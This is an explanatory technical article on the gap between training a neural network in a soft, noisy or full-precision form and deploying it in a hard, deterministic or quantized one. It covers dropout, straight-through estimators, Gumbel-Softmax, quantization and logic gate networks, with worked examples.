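# Training a neural network in a soft or noisy form and deploying it in a hard one: what changes, and whether safety findings and interpretations survive

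## What does it mean to train a network in one form and run it in another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Developers often train one version of the function and run a somewhat different one. The training version may use a weighted blend of several options where the deployed version picks one, add random noise to its signals that the deployed version leaves out, or store each weight in many bits where the deployed version uses only a few. Developers do this with robot controllers, image classifiers made of logic gates, and large language models compressed to save memory.

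The *training form* of a network is the version that learns, or that researchers analyse, and the *deployed form* is the version that users run. *Hardening* turns a soft or random choice into one fixed choice, usually the option with the highest weight. The two forms often give the same answers, but they are different functions, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

### Scores, probabilities and choices

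A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations, and they become the input of the next layer. In a language model the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

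pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly probability concentrates on the top option. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2, where the probability of denial increases to 0.079.

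The system still has to pick a token. Argmax returns the option with the highest score, and greedy decoding applies it at every step. Sampling draws an option at random according to the probabilities. With the numbers above and T = 1, a sampling agent denies the request about once in fifty calls, while a greedy agent with the same weights never does.

The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which depends on small changes having small, measurable effects. Softmax meets this condition. For example, raising the second logit from 1.35 to 1.36 raises the second option's probability from about 0.2017 to 0.2033. Argmax fails it because the same change leaves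 the first option on top, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero.

A common workaround is relaxation, which replaces the discrete choice with a smooth weighted mixture. Another, the straight-through estimator, keeps the hard choice but uses the gradient of a soft one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, used softmax as a differentiable substitute for argmax. Their soft samples approach one-hot vectors, lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, as the temperature approaches zero. They trained at temperatures above zero, where the samples are still mixtures, and converted the samples to one-hot vectors for evaluation.

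### The main pairs

| Where the forms differ | Training form | Deployed form | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Zeros replace a random share of activations; the rest grow to compensate | All activations stay, at their normal size | Switch the noise off |
| Logic gates | Each unit outputs a weighted mixture of gates | Each unit is one gate | Keep the gate with the highest weight |
| Masks over connections | A number between 0 and 1 per connection | 0 or 1 per connection | Cut at a threshold |
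| Policies and decoding | Actions or tokens come from random sampling | The likeliest option, or the action without noise | Take the argmax, or set the noise to zero |
| Weights | Full precision, sometimes with simulated rounding | A few levels, for example 16 at 4 bits | Round to a grid |

Logic gate networks are a clear example of hardening. Each unit takes two values and must end up as one of the 16 possible two-input Boolean gates, such as AND or OR. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) explains that training replaces every gate with a continuous version (AND becomes the product of its inputs) and has each unit output a softmax-weighted sum of all 16. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the highest logit. For example, a unit might have weight 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR. If its inputs are 1 and 0, AND outputs 0 and OR outputs 1, so the mixture outputs 0.4.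 After hardening, the unit is an AND gate and outputs 0. In exchange for this change, the finished network runs faster because it needs only Boolean operations.

Interpretability researchers often use soft masks to find a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task. There are far too many subsets to try one by one. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that gives each connection a number between 0 and 1, trains those numbers by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed, and then sets each number to 0 or 1 using a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a connection that ends training at 0.6 counts as fully present in the circuit that researchers study.

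In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, and its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Random variation, or noise, helps the system discover better actions, but random behaviour is unwelcome in a car or an industrial plant. A common practice is therefore to train with noise and deploy without it. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) analyses this practice. With less noise, training optimises something closer to the policy that will run, but learning can slow down badly or settle on a poor solution.

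### Rounding weights to a grid

Quantization stores each weight, activation or cached value as one of a few levels, which saves memory, time and energy. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) distinguishes two routes to a quantized model. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model without training it again on its task. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding in the forward pass during training. The updates go to a full-precision copy of the weights, called the latent weights, but the deployed model contains only the rounded values.

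The basic rounding rule, as *Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization* (2025) gives it, is:

rounded weight = s × clip(round(w / s))

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring levels, and clip forces the integer into the available range. Take a 4-bit grid with the integers −8 to 7, a scale of 0.1 and three weights:

- 0.23 divided by 0.1 is 2.3, which rounds to 2. The stored weight is 0.2, an error of 0.03.
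- −0.48 gives −4.8, which rounds to −5. The stored weight is −0.5, an error of 0.02.
- 0.91 gives 9.1, which rounds to 9. The largest available integer is 7, so the stored weight is 0.7, an error of 0.21.

A larger scale reduces the error in the third weight but increases it in the others. With s = 0.15, the three weights become 0.30, −0.45 and 0.90, with errors of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that a larger scale reduces clipping error but increases rounding error, which can reach half the scale. Practical methods choose scales and rounding directions more carefully than this, and some errors partly cancel inside the network, but the rounded model still has different weights from the original.

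### Why the two forms give different outputs

Dropout is a training technique that discourages a network from relying too heavily on particular units. At each training step, it sets each activation to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average activation unchanged. The deployed network runs without dropout.

Suppose p is one half and an activation has the value 1. In training, dropout makes it 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so its average is still 1. Suppose the next unit computes max(0, x − 1), a typical nonlinear unit with a threshold. It outputs 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 2, so its average output in the noisy network is 0.5. In the deterministic network, x is 1 and the unit outputs 0, which differs from the noisy average even though the average input is the same.

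The average noisy output and the deterministic output can differ because, for a nonlinear function f, the average of f(x) over random values of x usually differs from f applied to the average x. Without the threshold, the function x − 1 would output −1 and 1 in the two noisy cases, and their average of 0 would match the deterministic output. A nonlinear unit can also produce no gap on some inputs. For max(0, x + 1), the noisy outputs are 1 and 3, and their average of 2 matches the deterministic output because both noisy values land on the same straight stretch of the function. The size of the gap therefore depends on the data and the weights as well as the network's design.

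Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, named this difference the inference gap and showed that it is zero for affine functions, which only multiply by constants and add constants. They also bounded the gap across many layers. The bound depends on B × γ, where B is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch the difference between two inputs and γ is the average share of units that dropout keeps. It levels off with depth when B × γ is below 1 and grows exponentially when B × γ is above 1.

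Ma and colleagues then reduced the gap directly. For each training example, they ran the network once with dropout and once without, and added the squared distance between the two outputs to the loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the error of the deterministic network fell from 12.82% to 12.20%. The gap was probably the cause of the extra error. Without the penalty, averaging 100 noisy passes gave an error of 12.16%, about two thirds of a percentage point lower than the deterministic pass that stands in for that average, but took roughly 100 times the computation. With the penalty, the deterministic pass and the average had almost equal errors, at 12.20% and 12.21%.

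The problem has not gone away in current language models. These models normalise their activations, rescaling them to a standard overall size, before each main computation, and common implementations apply dropout ahead of that step. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, showed that this order undoes dropout's compensation. The noise makes the activations larger in the root-mean-square sense, normalisation divides by that larger number, and the average signal reaching the next layer shrinks in training but not in deployment. In their idealised model of a layer, the shrinkage factor is

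(1 + κp / (1 − p))^(−1/2)

where κ is the mean square of the part that dropout acts on, divided by the mean square of the whole signal. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the signal arrives about 9% weaker in training.

Applying dropout after normalisation removes the shift in the average, though the noise still adds variance. Vasylenko and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on texts of about 4,000 tokens, then asked it to find a planted fact in longer ones. With dropout in the usual place, the score fell from 100 to 82.2 at 8,000 tokens and 6.2 at 16,000. With dropout after normalisation, it stayed at 100 up to 256,000. Versions without dropout have no such mismatch and still scored 0 at 8,000, so much of the benefit comes from dropout's ordinary effect on learning. The evidence about the mismatch is the difference between the two placements. The noise also lowered performance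 at the training length, where the version with dropout after normalisation scored 74.1 on a broader test, against 83.5 without dropout.

Noise can do more damage when it is turned back on after training. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 small language models on true-or-false items and scored them with dropout off and on. Ten of the 19 did better with it off. One model's score fell from 0.735 to 0.497 with dropout on, which is about chance level. The test set had only 200 items, too few to read much into the smaller differences, but sampling error does not explain a drop that large.

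Soft logic gates have the same problem. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) points out that a soft network's output can differ from the average output of the hard networks that its gate probabilities describe. Suppose one gate outputs 1 in half of the hard networks and 0 in the other half, and its output feeds both inputs of an AND gate. In each hard network, the AND gate repeats the value it receives, so its average output across the networks is 0.5. The soft network multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and outputs 0.25.

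Averaging is only part of the explanation outside dropout. Argmax discards every option except the top one, so it can change the output of even a purely linear system, as it did with the mixture of AND and OR above. Rounding moves each weight to a nearby value, and the resulting errors pass through all the later layers. Each kind of conversion therefore needs its own measurements.

Those measurements have to cover more than average performance. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trained controllers with several levels of noise under a limit on some cost, switched the noise off, and compared both the performance and the cost. Removing the noise can push the cost over the limit even if performance improves. For example, a controller's action might be 1.1 plus random noise with standard deviation 1, with a cost of 1 whenever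 the action exceeds 1. In training, the action exceeds 1 about 54% of the time, so the average cost is 0.54, which is within a limit of 0.6. Without noise, the action is always 1.1, so the cost is 1 at every step and the controller breaks the limit.

Converting a network therefore raises the questions of whether it still performs as well and whether what was verified in one form still holds in the other. This could be a cost limit, a refusal of harmful requests, a formal proof or an account of how the network works.

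## How can a network that makes hard choices be trained by gradient descent?

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The backward pass multiplies the rates of change of all the operations between a weight and the loss. If one of those rates is zero, the product is zero and the weight gets no update.

Rounding blocks training for the same reason argmax does. The graph of round(w) is a staircase, flat except at its jumps, where the rate of change doesn't exist. Moving w from 0.20 to 0.21, for example, leaves the rounded value at 0, so the rate of change there is zero.

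*Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (Paulus, Choi and colleagues, 2020) points out that argmax has a gradient almost everywhere, and that the real obstacle is its jumps between flat regions. Suppose a unit outputs q = 1 with probability p and q = 0 otherwise, and the loss is (q − 0.4)². The loss is 0.36 when q is 1 and 0.16 when q is 0, so the average loss is 0.16 + 0.2p. Its slope with respect to p is 0.2, so training should lower p. But in any single random draw, a tiny change in p almost never changes q, so the gradient of each draw is 0, and averaging many draws gives 0 instead of 0.2. The ordinary gradient misses the occasional jumps in q, which are the only reason the average loss changes with p.

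### Estimating the gradient from hard random choices

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, recovers the missing slope. It runs the network with hard random choices and weights each loss by how strongly the probability of that choice depends on the parameters:

∇ E[f(z)] = E[f(z) × ∇ log p(z)]

Here z is the choice, f(z) is the resulting loss, p(z) is the probability of the choice, ∇ is the gradient and E is the average over random draws. In the example, ∇ log p(z) is 1/p when q is 1 and −1/(1 − p) when q is 0. At p = 0.5, a draw of 1 gives an estimate of 0.72 and a draw of 0 gives −0.32. Their average is 0.2, which is the true gradient, so the estimator is unbiased. It also works for any loss, smooth or not, because it doesn't differentiate f.

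The drawback is high variance. Neither estimate is close to the true gradient of 0.2, and one has the wrong sign. *Training Discrete Deep Generative Models via Gapped Straight-Through Estimator* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2022) attributes the variance to dividing by the probability of the choice. At p = 0.01, a draw of 1 gives an estimate of 36, while a draw of 0 gives about −0.16.

Subtracting a constant from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged and can reduce the noise. At p = 0.5, subtracting 0.26 makes both estimates 0.2. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) derives the best constant for each random unit. In a larger network, the loss also depends on the random draws of the other units, and a constant can't remove that variation.

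### Making the samples soft

Another approach makes the choice itself smooth. It starts from the Gumbel-Max trick, a way of drawing a random option that keeps the randomness separate from the network's parameters. For each option i, draw a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and choose the option with the highest total:

z = argmaxᵢ (log πᵢ + gᵢ)

This rule selects each option with exactly its probability πᵢ. Logits can replace the log-probabilities, because the two differ by the same constant for every option. If the customer-support agent has logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.6, −0.3 and 0.4, the totals are 2.6, 2.95, 0.7 and −0.6. The second total is the largest, so the agent escalates the case, although looking up the order was more probable.

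Gumbel-Softmax replaces the argmax with a softmax at temperature T:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / T) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / T)

With the same noise, a temperature of T = 1 gives the soft sample 0.383, 0.544, 0.057 and 0.016. At T = 0.1, the first two values are 0.029 and 0.971, and the others are almost zero. A low temperature brings the sample closer to a hard choice but makes the gradients vary more from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero.

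Paulus and colleagues explain that the gradient of a soft sample is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the soft network's average loss, E[L(y)], but a biased estimate of the gradient of the hard network's average loss, E[L(z)], which is the one that matters in deployment. The two averages converge as T approaches zero, provided the loss is bounded and continuous.

In practice the bias can be worth accepting. Jang and colleagues trained small networks with ten-way random choices to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With hard choices at test time, the loss was 59.0 for networks trained with Gumbel-Softmax and 73.1 for those trained with the score-function estimator.

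### Keeping the hard value and borrowing a gradient

The straight-through estimator (STE), which pairs a hard forward pass with a soft gradient, goes back to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bengio and colleagues. In its simplest form, the backward pass treats a threshold or rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged, so a rate of change of 1 replaces the true value of 0. Programmers can write the general version in one line:

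y = y_soft + stopgrad(y_hard − y_soft)

Stopgrad returns its input, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. The two copies of y_soft cancel in the forward pass, leaving y_hard, and only the first copy contributes a gradient in the backward pass. For rounding, y_soft is w and y_hard is round(w). With w = 0.3, the forward value is 0.3 + (0 − 0.3) = 0, and the gradient of y with respect to w is 1.

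The straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax takes y_soft from the softmax of the noisy totals and y_hard from their argmax. In the support-agent example at T = 1, the next layer receives 0, 1, 0, 0, while the gradient passes through 0.383, 0.544, 0.057, 0.016. Because y_soft and y_hard share the same noise, the largest soft value always belongs to the option the network chose. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this method to fit simulations of random reactions, keeping each simulated reaction exact and approximating only the gradient.

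Using soft samples in the forward pass gives the correct gradient for the function being trained, but users will run a different function. The STE uses a hard forward pass, so the loss is computed on the deployed function, but the gradient isn't the true gradient of that loss.

When training uses a soft forward pass, rounding the result to hard choices can raise the loss, even in a problem with no randomness. Suppose q must be 0 or 1 and the loss is again (q − 0.4)². A relaxation lets q take any value w between 0 and 1, and gradient descent settles at w = 0.4 with a loss of 0. Rounding gives q = 0, which is the better of the two options, but raises the loss to 0.16. Rounding can also pick the wrong options. If the loss is (q₁ + q₂ − 0.8)², gradient descent from equal starting values reaches 0.4 and 0.4. Both round to 0, for a loss of 0.64, although setting one to 1 and the other to 0 would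 give a loss of 0.04.

### A weight that never settles

The STE behaves differently on the one-weight problem. Let q = round(w), and keep w between 0 and 1. When q is 0, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8, which pushes w up. When q is 1, the gradient is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, which pushes w down. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 0.45, training repeats five steps forever:

| Step | w | q | Loss | Change in w |
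|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.16 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.16 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.16 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.36 | −0.12 |

The weight w oscillates around the rounding threshold of 0.5, and q is 0 only 60% of the time, even though the loss at q = 0 is less than half the loss at q = 1. The deployed value depends on when training stops. After step 4 it would be 1, because w has risen to 0.57, and after step 5 it would be 0, because w has fallen back to 0.45.

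The average loss over the cycle is 0.24. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) derives the same quantity for linear regression with a very small learning rate. When only the weights are quantized, the extra error is Δ²p(1 − p), where Δ is the distance between neighbouring levels and p is the position of the ideal weight between them, as a fraction of Δ. Here Δ is 1 and p is 0.4, which gives 0.24.

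The example is adapted from *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022), which showed that a smaller learning rate shrinks the swings but doesn't change how often they happen. Several refinements of the STE can't stop the oscillation either, because they multiply the gradient by a positive factor, which doesn't change the direction in which the weight is pushed.

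Nagel and colleagues found the same behaviour in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with 3-bit weights. Near the end of training, many weights lay right at a rounding threshold. To test how much their final positions mattered, they redrew the oscillating weights at random, in proportion to the time each had spent at its two levels. These networks averaged 69.58% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. The original network was no better than a typical random draw, at 69.50%. Choosing the levels by optimisation raised accuracy to 70.12%, and freezing oscillating weights during training raised it to 70.33%. The stopping time therefore had little effect on average accuracy in this network, though it determined which of many slightly different networks would be deployed.

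Oscillation did much more damage through batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance. The network records running averages of these statistics during training and uses them in deployment. Oscillating weights keep changing the outputs, so the averages may not fit the final weights. Recomputing the statistics after training raised the 3-bit MobileNetV2's accuracy from 64.97% to the 69.50% above. The same correction changed the accuracy of ResNet18, which has more weights per output, by less than 0.1 points.

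Oscillation may also have a benefit. In *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025) added a term to the loss that makes weights oscillate. At 3 bits or more, their method matched the accuracy of quantization-aware training on two image classifiers. It also kept accuracy close to that of the full-precision network at bit widths above the target bit width. These results don't contradict those of Nagel and colleagues. Moving between levels during training could make a network more robust to rounding, even if stopping mid-oscillation leaves some weights at the worse level.

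### Is it legitimate to replace zero with one?

Bengio and colleagues called the STE "clearly a biased estimator", and the random unit from the start of this section shows the bias. The STE gives a slope of −0.8 when q is 0 and 1.2 when q is 1, so its average is 2p − 0.8, while the true slope is always 0.2. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that the STE has the right sign for a single layer, though not necessarily for several. Even the single-layer claim needs a condition on the loss, because in this example the average has the wrong sign whenever p is below 0.4.

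The STE, though biased, trains better than unbiased estimators on some tasks and worse on others. In a digit-recognition test by Bengio and colleagues, a network with STE-trained switches had an error of 1.39%, against 1.89% with the unbiased estimator. *MuProp* (2015) introduced an unbiased estimator with lower variance and reported that it significantly outperformed the STE on certain tasks. Jang and colleagues later compared MuProp and the STE on networks with ten-way choices. MuProp had the lower loss for generating digits (107.0 against 110.9), and the STE had the lower loss for completing them (61.8 against 63.0).

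In *PARQ*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to this method. They note that the derivative of rounding is known to be exactly zero almost everywhere, so there is nothing to approximate. In their view, any approximation that replaces 0 with 1 "warrants scrutiny of the resulting bias and consequences on stability".

Nagel and colleagues reply that "bias" has no clear meaning in ordinary quantization-aware training. Bias is measured by comparing an estimate with the true gradient of an average over random choices, and deterministic rounding involves no random choices. They argue that the gradients for the latent weights are indeed wrong, but that the forward pass never uses those weights directly. The latent weights accumulate small updates until there are enough to change a rounded value. If training kept only the rounded weights, a small step from 0 to 0.08 would round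 back to 0, and the weight would never change.

Another defence treats the borrowed gradient as the real gradient of a noisier network. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) makes this argument for a family of smooth substitutes. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) interprets each version of the STE as smoothing a hard step with random noise. For example, if u is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of round(w + u) is w, which has a slope of 1. But smoothing each step separately isn't the same as smoothing the whole loss. In the one-weight problem, this noise makes q equal to 1 with probability w. The smoothed loss then has a slope of 0.2, but the STE's gradient still averages 2w − 0.8.

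Yang and Aamodt measured how much this error reduces accuracy. Nudging all the weights at random and observing the change in loss gives an estimate of the smoothed loss's slope, but an accurate estimate takes many forward passes. They used the STE's gradient to guide the nudges, so they needed only two extra forward passes per training step. For the same number of steps, accuracy rose by 1–8% on two small image transformers and by 1–2% on two ResNets. The STE's errors therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, although part of the gain comes from the extra computation.

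### What theory establishes

Jin and colleagues avoid the objection by interpreting the STE as a different algorithm. In their account, the algorithm computes the gradient at the rounded weights, where it is valid, and the latent weights accumulate these gradients. A proximal step then pulls the weights towards the allowed levels. In their own method, this pull starts gently and grows stronger until it becomes ordinary rounding, so the STE is the limiting case.

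They proved that the final weights, not just their average over training, approach the minimum of the loss plus a penalty for lying between levels. This matters for deployment because an average of rounded weights usually falls between levels. The proof requires both the loss and the penalty to be convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss isn't convex, and neither is the penalty that corresponds to immediate hard rounding, so the guarantee doesn't cover the ordinary STE. In practice the two methods performed similarly. On ResNet-50 they tied at 74.52% with 4-bit weights, and the gradual method led by 66.71% to 66.17% with 1-bit weights.

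Other proofs cover the STE directly, but only in simple networks. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) summarises earlier work on two-layer networks with hard activations and normally distributed inputs. With a suitable smooth substitute, the average STE gradient points in broadly the same direction as the true gradient of the expected loss, so following it reduces that loss. These results assume unlimited data and depend on the substitute, and a poor one can fail in practice. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), accuracy stalled below about 93% when the hidden layer used the simplest STE, but exceeded 98% when that layer used another estimator.

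Jeong and colleagues extended the theory to limited data. They analysed a two-layer network with 1-bit weights and activations in which only the first layer learns, the inputs are normally distributed, and a network of the same kind generates the labels. If each input has n dimensions, a number of examples proportional to n² is enough to bring the average of the rounded weights over training close to the correct weights, and rounding that average recovers them exactly. With a number of examples proportional to n⁴, the rounded weights themselves repeatedly reach the correct values. If the labels contain noise, the weights can also keep leaving those values, like the oscillating weight above. Rounding the average would work for that weight too, since q averages 0.4 over the cycle, which rounds to the better value, 0. In experiments, the guarantees failed for some data that weren't normally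 distributed, though normalising the data improved the results.

Ichikawa and colleagues showed that, for linear regression with a very large number of inputs, the error during STE training follows a predictable curve. It stays on a plateau, drops sharply and then levels off. The length of the plateau depends on the range that the quantization levels cover. A range that is too narrow slows learning and leaves a higher final error.

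The guarantees are weaker for deep networks. Li (2026), in *Q-MINO*, proposed a method that combines several recent STE gradients and proved that it converges to a region around a solution. The size of that region depends on the STE's error. The proof assumes that this error is bounded and applies to a smooth substitute for the quantized loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the rounded network is close to the best one available.

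## What is lost when a soft network is made hard?

The soft and hard versions of a logic gate network share the same wiring and differ only in what each neuron computes, which makes the cost of hardening easy to isolate. Each neuron's two inputs usually come through random connections that stay fixed. During training, its output is the softmax mixture from the first section:

a = Σ_g q_g × g(x, y), with q_g = exp(θ_g / T) / Σ_h exp(θ_h / T)

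Here x and y are the two inputs, g indexes the 16 continuous gates, and θ_g is the trainable logit of gate g. Hardening keeps only the gate with the largest weight q_g. The last layer has one group of neurons per class, and the network classifies an image by adding up each group's outputs and picking the class with the highest total.

Nobody can search directly for the best hard network, because there are too many candidates. Yousefi and colleagues, for example, trained networks with 12 layers of 256,000 neurons. Each neuron has 16 options, so the number of possible hard networks has about 3.7 million digits.

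### Three gaps and their sum

Gerlach compares four average losses: the trained soft network's, the best possible soft network's, that of the hard network that argmax produces, and the best possible hard network's. They give three gaps:

- training gap = trained soft − best soft
- relaxation gap = best soft − best hard
- discretization gap = argmax hard − trained soft

When the gaps are added, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the discrete optimality gap, which is the argmax network's loss minus the best hard network's loss. The training gap is never negative. The relaxation gap is never positive, because every hard network is also a soft network with all its weight on one gate per neuron. The discretization gap can have either sign.

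The two small rounding problems from the previous section show why the distinction matters:

| Loss | Training gap | Relaxation gap | Discretization gap | Discrete optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (q − 0.4)² | 0 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| (q₁ + q₂ − 0.8)² | 0 | −0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In the first problem, hardening raises the loss, but no hard solution has a lower loss than the hardened network. In the second, most of the increase was avoidable. A network trained in its hard form has no discretization gap, but it may still have ended up with poor gates.

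Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, splits the discretization gap differently and measures it in accuracy instead of loss. Hardening a neuron replaces its mixture of gates with one gate and replaces that gate's continuous formula with a Boolean operation. The selection gap is the accuracy lost in the first replacement, and the computation gap is the accuracy lost in the second. For example, the continuous AND of two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.42, but a Boolean AND can only output 0 or 1. If every input is 0 or 1, the continuous formulas match the Boolean gates exactly and the computation gap is zero. Kim therefore ran most tests on images whose pixels are all either black or white, where any remaining gap comes from selection.

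### Confident neurons in a bad network

Gerlach proved that hardening can do damage even where neurons strongly favor one gate. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of N neurons, the correct total is 1, and the loss is the squared error. Each neuron puts weight 1/N on the gate "always one" and the rest on "always zero". Each soft output is then 1/N, so the soft total is 1 and the loss is 0. Argmax selects "always zero" for every neuron, so the hard total is 0 and the loss is 1. A hard network with one neuron set to "always one" and the others to "always zero" would have a loss of 0.

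Increasing N from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the weight each neuron puts on a single gate from 99.9% to 99.9999%, but the discrete optimality gap stays at 1. The general theorem covers any loss for which some prediction is worse than the best one by an amount c. For any such loss, there are ever larger networks whose soft form is optimal and whose neurons all come closer to putting their full weight on one gate, while the gap stays at c. The result holds whether the spread of a neuron's weight is measured by entropy or by any other continuous measure.

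Kim showed that selection changes one neuron's output by at most (1 − w) × D, where w is the weight of the top gate and D is the largest difference between that gate's output and another gate's. In Gerlach's example, each neuron's error reaches this limit, which is only 1/N, but all N errors are in the same direction and add up to 1. In ordinary networks the errors can partly cancel.

The theorem shows that this failure can happen, but not that training usually produces it. The soft total is also 1 when one neuron is certain of "always one" and the others are certain of "always zero", and that network loses nothing when hardened. Running the hard network easily detects the failure, but checking each neuron's confidence is not enough.

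The same limitation applies to a method that controls each neuron's rounding error. In *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) built networks with three logical values, −1 (false), 0 (unknown) and 1 (true). Two inputs can take nine pairs of values, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates, too many for a softmax over all of them. Each neuron instead learns a polynomial with nine coefficients. Hardening evaluates the polynomial at the nine input pairs and rounds each result to −1, 0 or 1. An extra term in the training loss penalises the average squared distance between the results and their rounded values. This term equals the average squared error that hardening introduces into the neurons' truth tables, whatever the data.

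Reducing that average towards zero doesn't guarantee a small error for the whole network. If N neurons each output 1/N and round to 0, the average squared error is 1/N², but the sum of their outputs still falls from 1 to 0. Hidden neurons also receive values between −1, 0 and 1 during training, which the nine-pair check doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, Damera and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points with 48,000 neurons, 14.1 with 96,000 and 3.7 with 512,000. The accuracy of ordinary two-valued networks of the same sizes changed by less than a point in either direction, which is within the error of a test on 2,000 images. Those networks had only four or five layers, and the gap tends to grow with depth.

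### Lower temperatures, noise and hard choices

Annealing lowers the temperature during training until each mixture is almost a single option. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) used annealing to learn which earlier gate each input should connect to. At a temperature of 0.0001, each softmax put nearly all its weight on one connection, so the final argmax changed almost nothing.

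The disadvantage is that the gradient vanishes along with the gap. Kim showed that the gradient for the logit of gate j is proportional to

(1 / T) × w_j × (g_j − a)

where w_j is the gate's weight, g_j its output and a the output of the mixture. Take a neuron with two gates that output 1 and 0, and let the first gate's logit be higher by 1. At T = 1 the mixture is 0.73, so hardening changes the output by 0.27, and the expression equals 0.20. At T = 0.1 hardening changes the output by only 0.00005, but the expression has fallen to 0.0005. A neuron that has settled on the wrong gate then gets almost no signal to leave it. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) proposes two temperatures to avoid this: a low one in the forward pass, for nearly hard choices, and a high one in the backward pass, so that all the gates keep receiving gradients.

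Yousefi and colleagues chose gates with the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax, which combines Gumbel noise with a hard forward pass, and compared this method with ordinary soft training on CIFAR-10, using up to 48 hours of GPU time per run. Hardening lowered the accuracy of the ordinary networks by up to 3%, and the new method reduced this gap by 98%. It also reached the ordinary network's best hard accuracy 4.5 times faster, although the ordinary network was still improving when its time ran out. The gap grew with depth in the ordinary networks but stayed small with the new method.

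Many neurons in the ordinary network had never settled on a gate. Yousefi and colleagues counted a neuron as unused if its entropy was still typical of an untrained one. By this measure, 49.81% of the neurons were unused after ordinary training, and none were after training with the new method.

They explained the improvement by the curvature of the loss. Hardening moves the gate weights, which does less harm where the loss is nearly flat. Let f(z/T) be the loss as a function of the logits divided by the temperature. Their lemma gives the average loss under Gumbel noise as

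f(z/T) + (π² / 12T²) × tr(H) + a remainder of order 1/T³

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along all the logits. The first-order effect of the noise disappears because its average is the same for every logit, and adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax. The second-order effect is half the variance of the noise, π²/6T², times the trace. Minimising the average loss therefore also favours a low trace.

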